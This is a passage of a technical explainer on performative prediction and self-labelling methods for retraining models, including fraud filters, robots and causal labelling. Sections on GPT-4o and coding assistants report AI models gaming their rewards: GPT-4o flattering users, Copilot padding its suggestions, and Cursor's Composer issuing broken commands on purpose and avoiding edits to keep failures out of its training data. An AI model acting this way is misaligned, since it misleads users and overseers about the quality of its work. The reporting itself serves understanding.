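Each round of retraining chooses the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes with the parameters and the data. In the loan example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. It would fail if ε were 1.2.

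All the assumptions matter, because for each one they dropped, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case where retraining oscillates endlessly or diverges. If the loss has no curvature, for example, retraining can alternate between two extreme models forever, however weakly the predictions affect the data.

Cut-offs are a common reason for the condition to fail, because a tiny change in a score can change what happens to a person. Suppose the fraud filter blocks gift-card purchases and fraudsters abandon them. The few remaining purchases are legitimate, so a filter retrained on recent data allows gift-card purchases and the fraudsters return. Perdomo and colleagues give the simplest version, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Repeatedly retraining on the latest data then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo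 (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating was just low enough to qualify for help graduated at much higher rates than those just above the cut-off.

Farina and Perdomo show that predictions can settle instead of oscillating if the model retrains on all the data so far, not only the latest batch. In their version of the cut-off example, where a prediction of exactly one half also leads to the outcome 1, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach one half, while the outcomes keep alternating. They prove that if a learning procedure's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random mixture of the successive models approaches stability. The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond to predictions, but it does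 assume that the learner observes an example from the distribution each model creates, which selective labels can prevent.

A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. In the loan example, the stable prediction of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. A bank that predicted no risk and charged everyone the lowest rate would have an error of 0.05, because only 5% of borrowers would default. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one are close together when predictions have little effect on the data. When the effect is large, a bank can end up with an accurate model and twice as many defaults as necessary, and a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will not detect this. The bank could find out by giving a lower rate to some borrowers chosen at random.

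Borrowers may also change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by closing credit lines. In simulations by Perdomo and colleagues, these changes do not affect the borrower's chance of default. The same features therefore indicate a different risk than before, which is a concept shift caused by the model. Retraining can still settle near the bank's best strategy if the same condition on ε holds.

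### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Language models in public use learn from reactions to their own answers, and this contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by 27 April. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

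OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover properties such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It wrote that user feedback can "sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change alone, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed.

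OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. It tested the update on a small number of users, partly using the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and those users seemed to like the model. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none tracked flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

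### What chat feedback can teach a model

Users vote on answers less often than they give feedback in their next message, such as a complaint or a request to try again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of feedback in two large collections of chat logs. Training models on what users had asked for, as well as on whether they were pleased, improved answers to short questions in one benchmark but not to the longer, more complex questions in another.

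*WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions into five levels of satisfaction and uses them to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The data set contains about 186,000 labelled answers. Much of the work was deciding which reactions to trust. Users often respond angrily when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so training on these reactions directly would teach the model to comply. Many other messages express no clear opinion. *WildReward* counts some of these as positive if the user was pleased in an adjacent turn on the same topic, and discards the rest.

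There is also evidence that users know things a model cannot work out from the conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revises using a user's comment with answers it revises from the conversation alone, and finds that the comments contain information the models miss. This information may reflect only that user's preferences, which would not be useful for training a model that serves everyone, so the study also checks whether the comments contain advice that holds generally.

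### Coding assistants that retrain on programmers' choices

The fastest retraining loops with detailed public accounts come from Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX had renamed Grok Build by December 2026 (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

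Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these choices become rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 p − 0.25 (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The update rule is valid only for suggestions that the current version of the model produced, so Cursor releases each new version, collects reactions to it and trains again. This cycle took between 1.5 and 2 hours.

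The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79. The benefit was fewer interruptions. The reward also measures acceptance, so these figures do not show that the accepted code was better.

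GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this risk for Copilot, a rival product. Maximising the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to measure how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning still raised its reward by padding its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

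In 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a retraining cycle of about five hours, including automatic tests before each release. In live comparisons, the retrained model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures reflect what programmers want more closely than a key press does, though the gains are small.

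Composer also learned to avoid bad labels. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model then began to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In both cases the model created selective labels by acting in ways that kept its likely failures from being labeled, much as a lender can avoid defaults by refusing loans.

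Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done complain. That holds for a broken command, which the user sees fail. It is less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which drew favourable reactions in the live test. The argument also depends, as they state, on the reward capturing what users want.

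Cursor supplements user reactions with synthetic tasks, and it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many of these tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's original tests pass. Passing a test does not depend on whether a programmer likes the result, though Cursor reports that the model learned to exploit some of the synthetic tasks as well.

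## Labels from rules, physics and other sensors

Software can label new data using a fraud analyst's rules of thumb, the law of gravity or a second sensor. Someone writes down the knowledge or installs the sensor once, and the software can then label any amount of new data for as long as the knowledge holds. Similarly, a program's tests can grade new code from a model because whoever wrote the tests already specified what the program should do.

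### Combining fallible rules

A *labelling function* is a short program that takes an input and returns a label or abstains. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence states that a gene causes a disease. One function looks up the gene and disease in a database and labels a few sentences accurately, while another applies a rough heuristic to many more. Training a model on the combined output of such sources is a form of *weak supervision*. The main difficulty is deciding how much to trust each source without true labels to check it against.

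Suppose a bank has a queue of suspicious payments, half of them fraudulent, and three rules that label every payment as fraud or legitimate. A travel rule compares the locations of a card's recent payments and is right 90% of the time. A device rule checks whether the customer has used the phone or computer before and is right 70% of the time. A time-of-day rule is right 60% of the time. Each rule is as accurate on fraud as on legitimate payments, and the rules make their mistakes independently.

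The bank does not know these accuracies, but it can work them out from how often the rules agree. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the travel and device rules agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of payments. The travel and time rules agree on 58%, and the device and time rules on 54%. Let c_ij be the share of payments on which rules i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree, and let p_i be the accuracy of rule i. Then

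c_ij = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The three values of c are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the travel rule's two values and dividing by the third cancels the other rules' accuracies:

(2p_travel − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so p_travel = 0.9

Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the bank must also assume that its rules are right more often than wrong. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this three-way solution. Ratner and colleagues instead search for the accuracies and abstention rates that make the observed outputs most likely.

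Now suppose the travel rule labels a payment as fraud and the other two label it as legitimate. The probability of fraud is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72

The bank trains its filter on this probability, weighting the loss for "fraud" by 0.72 and the loss for "legitimate" by 0.28, so an uncertain label affects the filter less than a near-certain one. The filter uses all of a payment's features, so it can also score payments on which every rule abstains.

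Ratner and colleagues tested the method on extracting relations, such as those between genes and diseases, from news articles and from research papers in two fields. Each task had between 7 and 146 labelling functions. The researchers had previously combined them in an ordered script, where the first function that applied decided the label. Tuning such a script often took weeks. Estimating each function's accuracy instead raised the F1 score from 35.1 to 37.0 on the news articles and from 57.2 to 60.8 on papers about genes and drugs. In a separate trial, a few bioinformatics researchers wrote functions for less than eight hours, and the resulting model came within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels.

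The calculation depends heavily on the rules making mistakes independently. If the bank replaced the time rule with a copy of the device rule, the two would always agree, and the formula would rate both as 100% accurate and the travel rule as only 66% accurate. Exact copies are rare, but rules that read the same data field often fail together. If a software fault sent amounts in cents instead of euros, every rule based on the amount would go wrong at once, and the formula would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two labeling functions are similar, or that one corrects the other's mistakes, and include this in the estimate. Doing so raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text.

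Their basic model also assumes that the two classes are equally common. About 0.2% of all the bank's payments are fraudulent, and at that rate the same three outputs would imply a 0.5% probability of fraud instead of 72%.

### Rules whose accuracy drifts

Suppose families begin to share one card across several phones, while fraudsters stop cloning cards and buy online. Legitimate payments now look like impossible journeys, and much of the fraud involves no journey at all, so the travel rule's accuracy falls to 60%. When it alone signals fraud, the true probability is

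0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.072 / 0.240 = 0.30

A bank that still uses the old accuracies will compute 0.72 and label the payment as fraud.

The error also affects other combinations of outputs. If the rules make mistakes independently, the best single label comes from a weighted vote in which each rule has the weight ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the rule's accuracy. The old weights are 2.20 for the travel rule, 0.85 for the device rule and 0.41 for the time rule. The travel rule outweighs the other two together, so the combined label always matches its output, and the label's accuracy falls with the rule's from 90% to 60%. With up-to-date weights, the combined label would be right 70% of the time.

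The bank can detect the change from the agreement rates, without any labels. The travel rule now agrees with the device rule on 54% of payments instead of 66%, and with the time rule on 52% instead of 58%, while the device and time rules agree as often as before. Over 1,000 payments, the sampling error of an agreement rate is about 1.6 points, so the bank would notice the 12-point fall quickly. The bank can draw this conclusion only by assuming that the rules' mistakes are still independent and that each rule is still better than chance.

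The bank must then decide how many past payments to use for these rates. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, show that with n rules and the latest r inputs, the error in every c_ij is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(2 ln(n(n − 1)/δ) / r) + 12 × (total change in the accuracies over those r inputs)

A longer window shrinks the sampling term but increases the drift term. Earlier methods required a limit, set in advance, on how fast the accuracies could change, and a bank would have to guess it. This method starts with the latest input and keeps doubling the window while the agreement rates in the longer and shorter windows differ by no more than sampling error would explain. Mazzetto and colleagues prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window.

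They first tested it on a simulated stream of 20,000 examples with three sources, two of them 90% accurate and one 60% accurate. A different source became the weak one after 5,000 examples and again after 15,000. After each change, the method used the old accuracies for a while, then shortened its window and found the new ones. On video of tennis matches, where six sources judged whether a rally was in progress, no fixed window was best throughout. The adaptive method did about as well as the best fixed window, which nobody could have identified without labels.

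The accuracy estimates become very sensitive to errors in the agreement values when rules are barely better than chance. The error in an estimated accuracy can be as large as 2.5ε/τ², where ε is the error in the agreement values and τ is the weakest rule's margin above 50%. If the weakest rule is 60% accurate, τ is 0.1, and an error of 0.001 in the agreement values can cause an error of up to 25 percentage points in an accuracy estimate.

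A rule whose accuracy falls below 50% causes a worse failure, because the formula takes a square root and never returns less than 50%. If the travel rule's accuracy fell to 30%, the method would estimate 70% and count the rule's alarms as evidence of fraud when they had become evidence against fraud. A change that affects only a few payments is also hard to detect. During the gift-card scam, a rule that treats small purchases as legitimate would still be right about most of them, so its average accuracy would hardly change.

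### Laws of physics in place of labels

Labelling functions handle one input at a time. A physical law instead constrains a whole series of outputs, and a network can learn by making its own outputs obey the law. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained a network to find the height of a thrown pillow in webcam images. They recorded 65 throws, 602 images in all, at ten images per second. The height of a falling object after time t is

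h(t) = h₀ + v₀t + at²

Gravity fixes a, while the starting height h₀ and starting speed v₀ differ between throws. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network predicts a height separately for each of five consecutive images.
2. The software finds the h₀ and v₀ that bring the curve as close as possible to the five predictions, keeping a fixed.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the remaining gaps between the predictions and the curve.

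On new images, the network's predictions had a correlation of 90.1% with hand-marked heights. A network trained on hand-marked heights reached 94.5%. Correlation ignores any constant offset in the heights, which the law can't determine because it would still hold if every height were a metre greater.

The method works here because few other things in the images follow a curve of exactly this shape. A network that predicted the same height for every image would have a large loss, since constant heights do not curve. Weaker laws are easier to satisfy with wrong predictions. In a second experiment, the network had to find the position of a person walking at constant speed. Multiplying the correct positions by any number, including zero, gives positions that also satisfy this law. A network that ignores the image and always outputs the same position therefore has zero loss, and Stewart and Ermon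 found that training always produced such a network unless they prevented it. A network can also minimise entropy by ignoring its input and always giving the same output.

The training reward favoured outputs that varied within a sequence, which ruled out a constant output. It also penalised outputs outside the range 0 to 10, because otherwise the reward would have grown without limit. The network's predictions had a 95.4% correlation with the true positions, compared with 80.5% for a network that had overfitted its labels from only 11 walks. The evaluation rescaled the predictions separately for each walk, so the result shows that the network had learned how each person moved, but not necessarily where that person was in the room.

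Logical rules have trivial solutions too. Stewart and Ermon also trained a pair of networks to recognise two video-game characters, Peach and Mario, using only the rule that Mario appears whenever Peach does. Answering "yes" to both for every image satisfies this rule without recognising anything, so Stewart and Ermon added loss terms that favoured varied answers.

A network trained this way can adapt to a new room by training on fresh video from that room, because gravity is the same there. Other conditions, such as the camera's frame rate, can change. If a new camera recorded 20 images per second and the software still assumed ten, the true curve would be four times flatter than the assumed one, and the network would learn to exaggerate every movement fourfold while still satisfying the law. The simple equation also fails when an object bounces. *Physics-Informed Tracking (PIT)* (Hovad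 and Engsig-Karup, 2026) builds a physics module into the network that tracks the object. Its label-free loss compares detected positions with a trajectory that obeys the known dynamics. The paper reports consistent sub-pixel accuracy for a different variant, which trains on the true positions, speeds and bounces from a simulator.

Designing a constraint and ruling out its trivial solutions can take considerable time, but the work does not grow with the amount of data. This approach is unlikely to help a bank detect fraud, because fraud does not follow an equation of this kind.

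### Sensors that label for other sensors

The robot that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, used its lasers to label images from its camera (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006, *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*). The lasers could not measure the ground far enough ahead for driving at high speed. The software used the lasers to find a drivable patch nearby, learned what that patch looked like in the camera image, and then searched the image for similar ground farther away. Analysis of the race logs showed that the robot could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

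More recent systems also use a sensor that is reliable within a small area to label data for one that covers more. In *Learning-on-the-Drive*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2023) note that an off-road vehicle travelling faster than 10 metres per second has to assess ground over 50 metres ahead, but measurements from lidar, a laser scanner, become noisy beyond 30 metres. Their system trains a camera model on nearby lidar measurements during the drive. After 45 seconds of learning in a new place, it predicted drivable ground 43.4% better than lidar alone and 164% better than a camera model that did not adapt.

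A camera with a narrow view can also label data for a sensor with a wider one. In *Factorized Spatio-Temporal Convolutions for Human Pose Estimation from Planar Lidar*, Arreghini, Nava and colleagues (2026) used a service robot whose depth camera tracks people's bodies within a 65-degree view. Its lidar scans all 360 degrees, but only in a flat plane near the floor, where a person can look much like furniture. The camera labels the lidar scans where the two views overlap, and training ignores every other direction. The network processes each direction the same way, so what it learns in front of the robot also applies behind it.

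They began with a network trained on a public lidar data set and split their own recordings into three parts to simulate three days of use. With the alarm threshold set to find 80% of people, only 13.5% of the initial network's detections were correct. This rose to 51.6% after the first day, 65.1% after the second and 79.4% after the third. However, training treats a person the camera missed as empty space, so if poor lighting kept the body tracker from recognising people in dark clothes, the lidar network would learn to ignore them as well.

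### Robots that label the ground they cross

Whether ground is passable depends on the robot as well as the ground, so a robot's own movement is a natural source of labels. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, measure how well a robot carries out its commands. If it should move at speed v̄ but actually moves at v, in two directions x and y, then

e = ½[(v̄_x − v_x)² + (v̄_y − v_y)²]

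and the ground's score falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as e grows. The software tracks the robot's position, so it can find the same piece of ground in images that the camera took earlier from a distance. It assigns the score to that part of the image and trains a small network on it. A person drives the robot around for a few minutes, and in less than five minutes of training the network learns to separate passable from impassable ground.

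The robot learns only about ground that it has covered. Mattamala and colleagues label all other ground as impassable and estimate a confidence for each area from how closely it resembles the ground already covered. According to *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025), models that learn only from where people drove tend to overfit, because the data contain only one class, passable ground. Collecting examples of bad ground is also a problem, because driving over hazardous terrain to label it can be dangerous, as *CATNAV* (2026) points out.

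In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) tested how much the labelling of ground outside a vehicle's path matters. They used 104,083 images from an all-terrain vehicle and turned its path into labels in three ways. The simplest labels only the strip under the wheels as passable and takes negative examples from outside it. The second divides the image into regions, such as a trail or a patch of grass, and labels a whole region as passable if the strip covers at least 5% of it. The other regions get no label, except the sky, which counts as impassable. The third does much the same with clusters of image patches that look alike. They trained the same small network on each set of labels and on hand-labelled images, then ran each version on a wheeled robot over the same route of about 1.1 kilometres on the same day. The last column shows how well the predictions overlapped with human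 labels on a separate benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training labels | Autonomy | Interventions by the operator | Overlap with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that the path crosses | 99.0% | 3 | 0.749 |
| Clusters that the path crosses | 97.7% | 3 | 0.418 |
| Human labels | 96.3% | 7 | 0.824 |
| Driven strip only | 87.5% | 8 | 0.366 |

Human labels gave the best result on the benchmark but not in the field. The field test covered a single route with few interventions, so chance could explain the difference between human labels and the two best alternatives. Autonomy was much lower with labels for only the driven strip, which is stronger evidence that labelling that ground alone is not enough.

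Bonilla and colleagues also warn that such labels reflect the abilities of the vehicle that produced them. If a heavy vehicle crushes a bush, the software labels bushes as passable, and a smaller robot trained on that label will get stuck. In their own test, one vehicle used labels from another, without obvious harm on that route.

Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, found that two robots needed different labels for the same kind of ground. They first record about five minutes of movement on a smooth surface, such as asphalt. A network compresses the readings from motors, joints and motion sensors, and other ground is scored by how similar its readings are to those from the smooth surface. In a forest, the ground got a medium score from the wheeled robot, which drove over low branches with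 little effort, and a low score from the four-legged robot, whose legs got stuck. Using one robot's model on the other therefore amounts to a concept shift, because the same image needs a different label. Further training on the second robot's own forest data corrected the model's preference.

The choice of signal also affects how much effort a robot's paths take. In one test area, Hindel and colleagues measured the effort of a legged robot's chosen paths, based on typical motor current for each terrain. The effort was 3.28 with their own scores, 6.18 with the speed-error labels of Mattamala's team, 6.53 with vibration and 7.98 with raw motor torque. A robot can follow its commands well on ground that takes a lot of energy to cross, so speed error does not necessarily reflect energy use.

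Online learning can also overwrite what the robot's model learned earlier. When the legged robot encountered 11 kinds of ground in sequence, the average overlap between predicted and true terrain maps was 10%. Replay, which here mixes 200 stored image features from earlier terrain into training, raised it to 37%. Storing only 20 features or replaying features less often worked less well.

Vehicles can also label data for each other. In driving simulations, *Learning from Distributed Eyes* (2026) combines the views of several cars into pseudo-labels for a new environment. This can help when one car clearly sees something that another sees badly, but all the cars could still make the same mistake if their detection models are similar.

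### Language models as labellers

A large language model can label data from written instructions, without labelled examples. It can also write labelling functions, which an analyst can read before they are used. *DALL* (2026) combines language models with data programming and active learning, in which software chooses examples for people to label.

The quality of a language model's labels depends on the task. Studies reviewed in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) found that language models match or outperform paid online workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. They struggle with specialised vocabulary and subtle context. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on labelling hate speech in Bangla, a language with relatively little training data, and found widespread bias and strong sensitivity to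 small changes in the wording of the instructions. Larger models were not consistently more reliable, and some smaller ones were more stable.

Average accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose a scam detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary messages. If 1% of messages are scams, the detector is about 95% accurate, yet it flags 5.9% of messages, nearly six times the true share of scams. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) finds that language models' biases distort estimates of how common a category is, and recommends measuring the error for each class on a small set with reliable human labels. In the scam example, the confusion-matrix correction for label shift would recover the true 1%, but only if the detector's error rates are the same on new messages.

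Some worries about bias may be overstated. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human annotators on four data sets. The annotators' demographic groups mattered little to how often the models agreed with them. The choice of model, the instructions and how much people disagreed among themselves mattered far more. However, a model that agrees equally well with every group can still flag too many messages and so overestimate how common scams are.

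A language model can correct a filter after a shift only if it does not make the same mistakes. If its training data include many reports of gift-card scams, it may correctly label small gift-card purchases that the filter classifies as safe. If the scam is newer than the training data, both may classify these purchases as legitimate, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the label is right. Rephrasing the question to the model does not provide independent votes either. As with the copied device rule, the accuracy estimate would rise because the answers share their mistakes.

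The bank can reduce this risk by adding new knowledge to the instructions. An analyst who has investigated a few cases can describe the scam in a paragraph, and the model can then use that description to label thousands of payments. If fraudsters switch from gift cards to prepaid phone credit, their payments may no longer match the description, so it has to be kept current. The bank must also check the model against reliable human labels from after the switch, because an older set would contain none of the new fraud.

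## Labelling a cause by its effect

*Causal self-labelling* labels an event using a sensor that detects only an effect of that event. A laser scanner, by contrast, can label a camera image because both sensors observe the same patch of ground. In a university workshop, Ren and colleagues trained a model to recognise from video when a worker switches a 3D printer on or off, and put a power meter on the printer. The printer's power use changes soon after someone presses the button, so video from just before such a change probably shows a worker pressing it. The system can label that video without anyone watching it.

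The meter cannot replace the video model, because it shows the press only afterwards. Ren (2023), in *Interactive Causality Enabled Adaptive Machine Learning*, suggests using such video models to prevent operating mistakes, which requires recognising an action while the worker is still performing it.

### How the system makes a label

The method needs three models:

- The *task model* is the one that has to adapt. It receives data about the cause and predicts the effect. In the workshop, it locates the worker's joints in each video frame and classifies the movement as operating the printer or not.
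- The *effect detector* finds changes of state in the effect's data, here the printer's power use.
- The *time-lag model* estimates, from the effect's data alone, how much earlier the cause occurred. In the workshop, it combines a lookup table with a normal distribution of lags.

Suppose the power use jumps at 10:00:09 and the time-lag model estimates a lag of four seconds. The system stores the video clip ending at 10:00:05 with the label "operating". Once it has enough clips, it retrains the task model on them.

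Power changes provide only positive examples, so the workshop system takes its negative examples from random moments when the power use did not change. This is reasonable if workers seldom touch the printer, but if someone presses the button and the printer fails to respond, that clip could enter the training data as "not operating".

### What has to stay the same

The method assumes that the causal relation and its lag change less than the relation the task model has to learn. New workers, different clothes or a moved camera can change how the video looks, but pressing the button still switches the printer on after about the same delay.

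Ren lists four conditions for using the method. Objects or people must interact, the causal relation must be known, and the effect's data must contain information about the lag. The effect should also be easier to recognise than the cause, since otherwise there is little to gain.

The condition on the lag rules out many uses in banking. Suppose criminals tamper with a shop's card reader, copy a customer's card and later spend money with it. The cause is the purchase at that shop and the effect is a disputed payment, which the bank can easily recognise. But the criminals may wait a day or six months before using the copy, and the bank can infer little about the delay from the disputed payment. It therefore can't tell from one card's disputes which earlier purchase exposed the card.

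The system also assigns wrong labels when something else causes the same effect. If a timer switches the printer on, it will label whatever the nearest worker was doing as "operating". *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard for software agents that learn from the delayed effects of their own actions. The safeguard finds the lag that best links an action to the effect, and records the link only if it is stronger than the links for competing recent actions by a set margin. This requires repeated trials of the actions, which are easier for a software agent to run than for a workshop.

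### A proof with two variables

Ren, Yen and Li (2024), in *A Self-Labeling Method for Adaptive Machine Learning by Interactive Causality*, analysed the method mathematically. Their example has a cause x and an effect y that change over time:

dx/dt = f(x) + d(x)

dy/dt = y + h(x)

Here f describes how the cause normally develops, h describes how the cause drives the effect, and d is the shift, which is zero during the original training. Each run starts with the cause at x1 and the effect at y1. It ends when the cause reaches x2, by which time the effect has reached y2. The task model has to predict y2 from x1. The lag is the length of the run.

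Suppose f(x) = x, h(x) = x, x1 = 80, x2 = 100 and y1 = 10. Before the shift, the cause takes ln(100/80) = 0.223 units of time to grow from 80 to 100, and the effect grows from 10 to 34.81 in that time. The shift d(x) = x doubles the cause's speed, so the cause reaches 100 in 0.112 units and the effect reaches only 21.74. The correct prediction for x1 = 80 has changed from 34.81 to 21.74, which is a concept shift.

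The time-lag model learned before the shift that a run of length t ends with the effect at

y2 = x2 t + y1 eᵗ = 100t + 10eᵗ

Self-labelling then works as follows:

1. The effect detector measures a final effect of 21.74.
2. The time-lag model solves 100t + 10eᵗ = 21.74 and gets a lag of 0.106, slightly shorter than the true 0.112.
3. The system goes back 0.106 units in the recording of the cause and finds the value 80.87 instead of 80.
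4. The task model trains on the pair (80.87, 21.74).

Doing this for every starting value gives the relation that the task model learns:

y2 = x2 ln √(x2/x1) + y1 √(x2/x1)

At x1 = 80 this gives 22.34, so the error is 0.60, compared with 13.07 for a model that keeps the old relation. The table adds two other starting values, calculated from the same equations.

| Starting cause x1 | Correct effect after the shift | Self-labelling | Old relation |
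|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.74 | 22.34 | 34.81 |
| 40 | 52.57 | 61.63 | 116.63 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 146.75 | 330.26 |

Self-labelling is much closer to the truth in every row, but its error grows from 3% to 47% as the runs get longer, because the shift also changes the relation between effect and lag. The correct formula is now y2 = 100(1 − e⁻ᵗ) + 10eᵗ, because a cause that grows faster towards the same end point spends the run at lower values and drives the effect less. The old and new formulas nearly agree for short lags but diverge for long ones. So even in this example, the lag relation is more stable than the task relation but not constant.

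The system could also work forwards, estimating the lag from the cause and then waiting for the effect. In the example, it would wait the old 0.223 units, twice as long as the run now takes, and record an effect of 37.5, which is worse than keeping the old relation. Working backwards does better because it starts from an effect measured after the shift.

The general theorem covers positive x and y, with an h that is positive and increasing or negative and decreasing. It guarantees that self-labelling is then closer to the correct relation than the old relation is, unless the shift reverses the direction in which the cause moves, for example from growing to shrinking. For negative x and y, Ren found that the guarantee holds only when the direction reverses.

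### What the proof holds fixed

The proof covers only shifts in how the cause develops. The effect's equation stays the same, so the same course of the cause still produces the same effect. In the workshop, the proof would cover workers who move differently but not a firmware update that makes the printer wait longer before it draws power. The proof also requires every run to start with the same y1 and end at the same x2. The shift can depend on the state of the cause but not on time, and each variable has only one dimension.

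The proof also assumes that methods using pseudo-labels learn nothing from the new data and so keep the old relation exactly. This is a strong assumption, because self-training often does better when classes form clusters that move in small steps. The theorem is therefore best read as a comparison with an unadapted source model.

The original proof assumes that the detector and the time-lag model make no errors except those the shift causes. Ren and colleagues later added an error factor for each. In the worked case, their formula gives 19.5 if the lag estimates are 30% too long and 27.7 if they are 30% too short. Detector errors of 30% give 17.2 or 31.9, depending on their direction. All four values are closer to 21.74 than the old relation's 34.81 is, though 31.9 is not much closer.

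### Chains and joint causes

Real processes involve more than two variables, and Ren and colleagues extended the method to four basic arrangements.

In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third, and the lags add up:

t_AC = t_AB + t_BC

If a printer's controller responds one second after a button press and its heater starts three seconds after that, the system can use the heater's start to label video from four seconds earlier, without observing the controller. However, the errors in the two lags also combine.

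When one cause has several effects, any of them may be able to label it. Several effects together can give a more detailed label than one, but to use them all, the system has to look back over the longest lag. The workshop software keeps early effects in a queue while it waits for later ones. If the later ones don't arrive in time and the cause is still ambiguous, it discards the queued effects.

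When two events together produce one effect, each event needs its own time-lag model. The system cuts a segment from each cause's recording and gives both segments to the task model, which learns whether the effect needs both causes or only one. Timing errors matter less if the causes persist. A lever that stays down until the machine starts will still be down in a clip that is two seconds off, but a quick button press may fall outside the clip.

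The hardest case is a cause that can reach its effect by either of two routes with different time lags. The system can observe the intermediate event to identify the route, or it can train a single time-lag model to recognise the route from the effect, as in the colliding-balls simulation below.

### Simulations with falling balls

Ren tested the method in a physics simulation of a ball falling onto a landscape with hills, holes and walls. The task model used the ball's starting position to predict which of four types of ground it would end up on. The time-lag model used the ball's final position and number of bounces to estimate when it had started to fall. The distribution shift was a wind that was absent from the original training data.

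The task model began with 800 labelled examples and then received up to 2,500 more. The table shows its accuracy with all 2,500 under self-labelling, the best of eight semi-supervised methods (which use pseudo-labels or similar techniques), and training on true labels.

| Labels for the additional examples | No wind | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Best semi-supervised method | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Self-labelling | 74.8% | 74.4% |
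| True labels | 81.0% | 79.4% |

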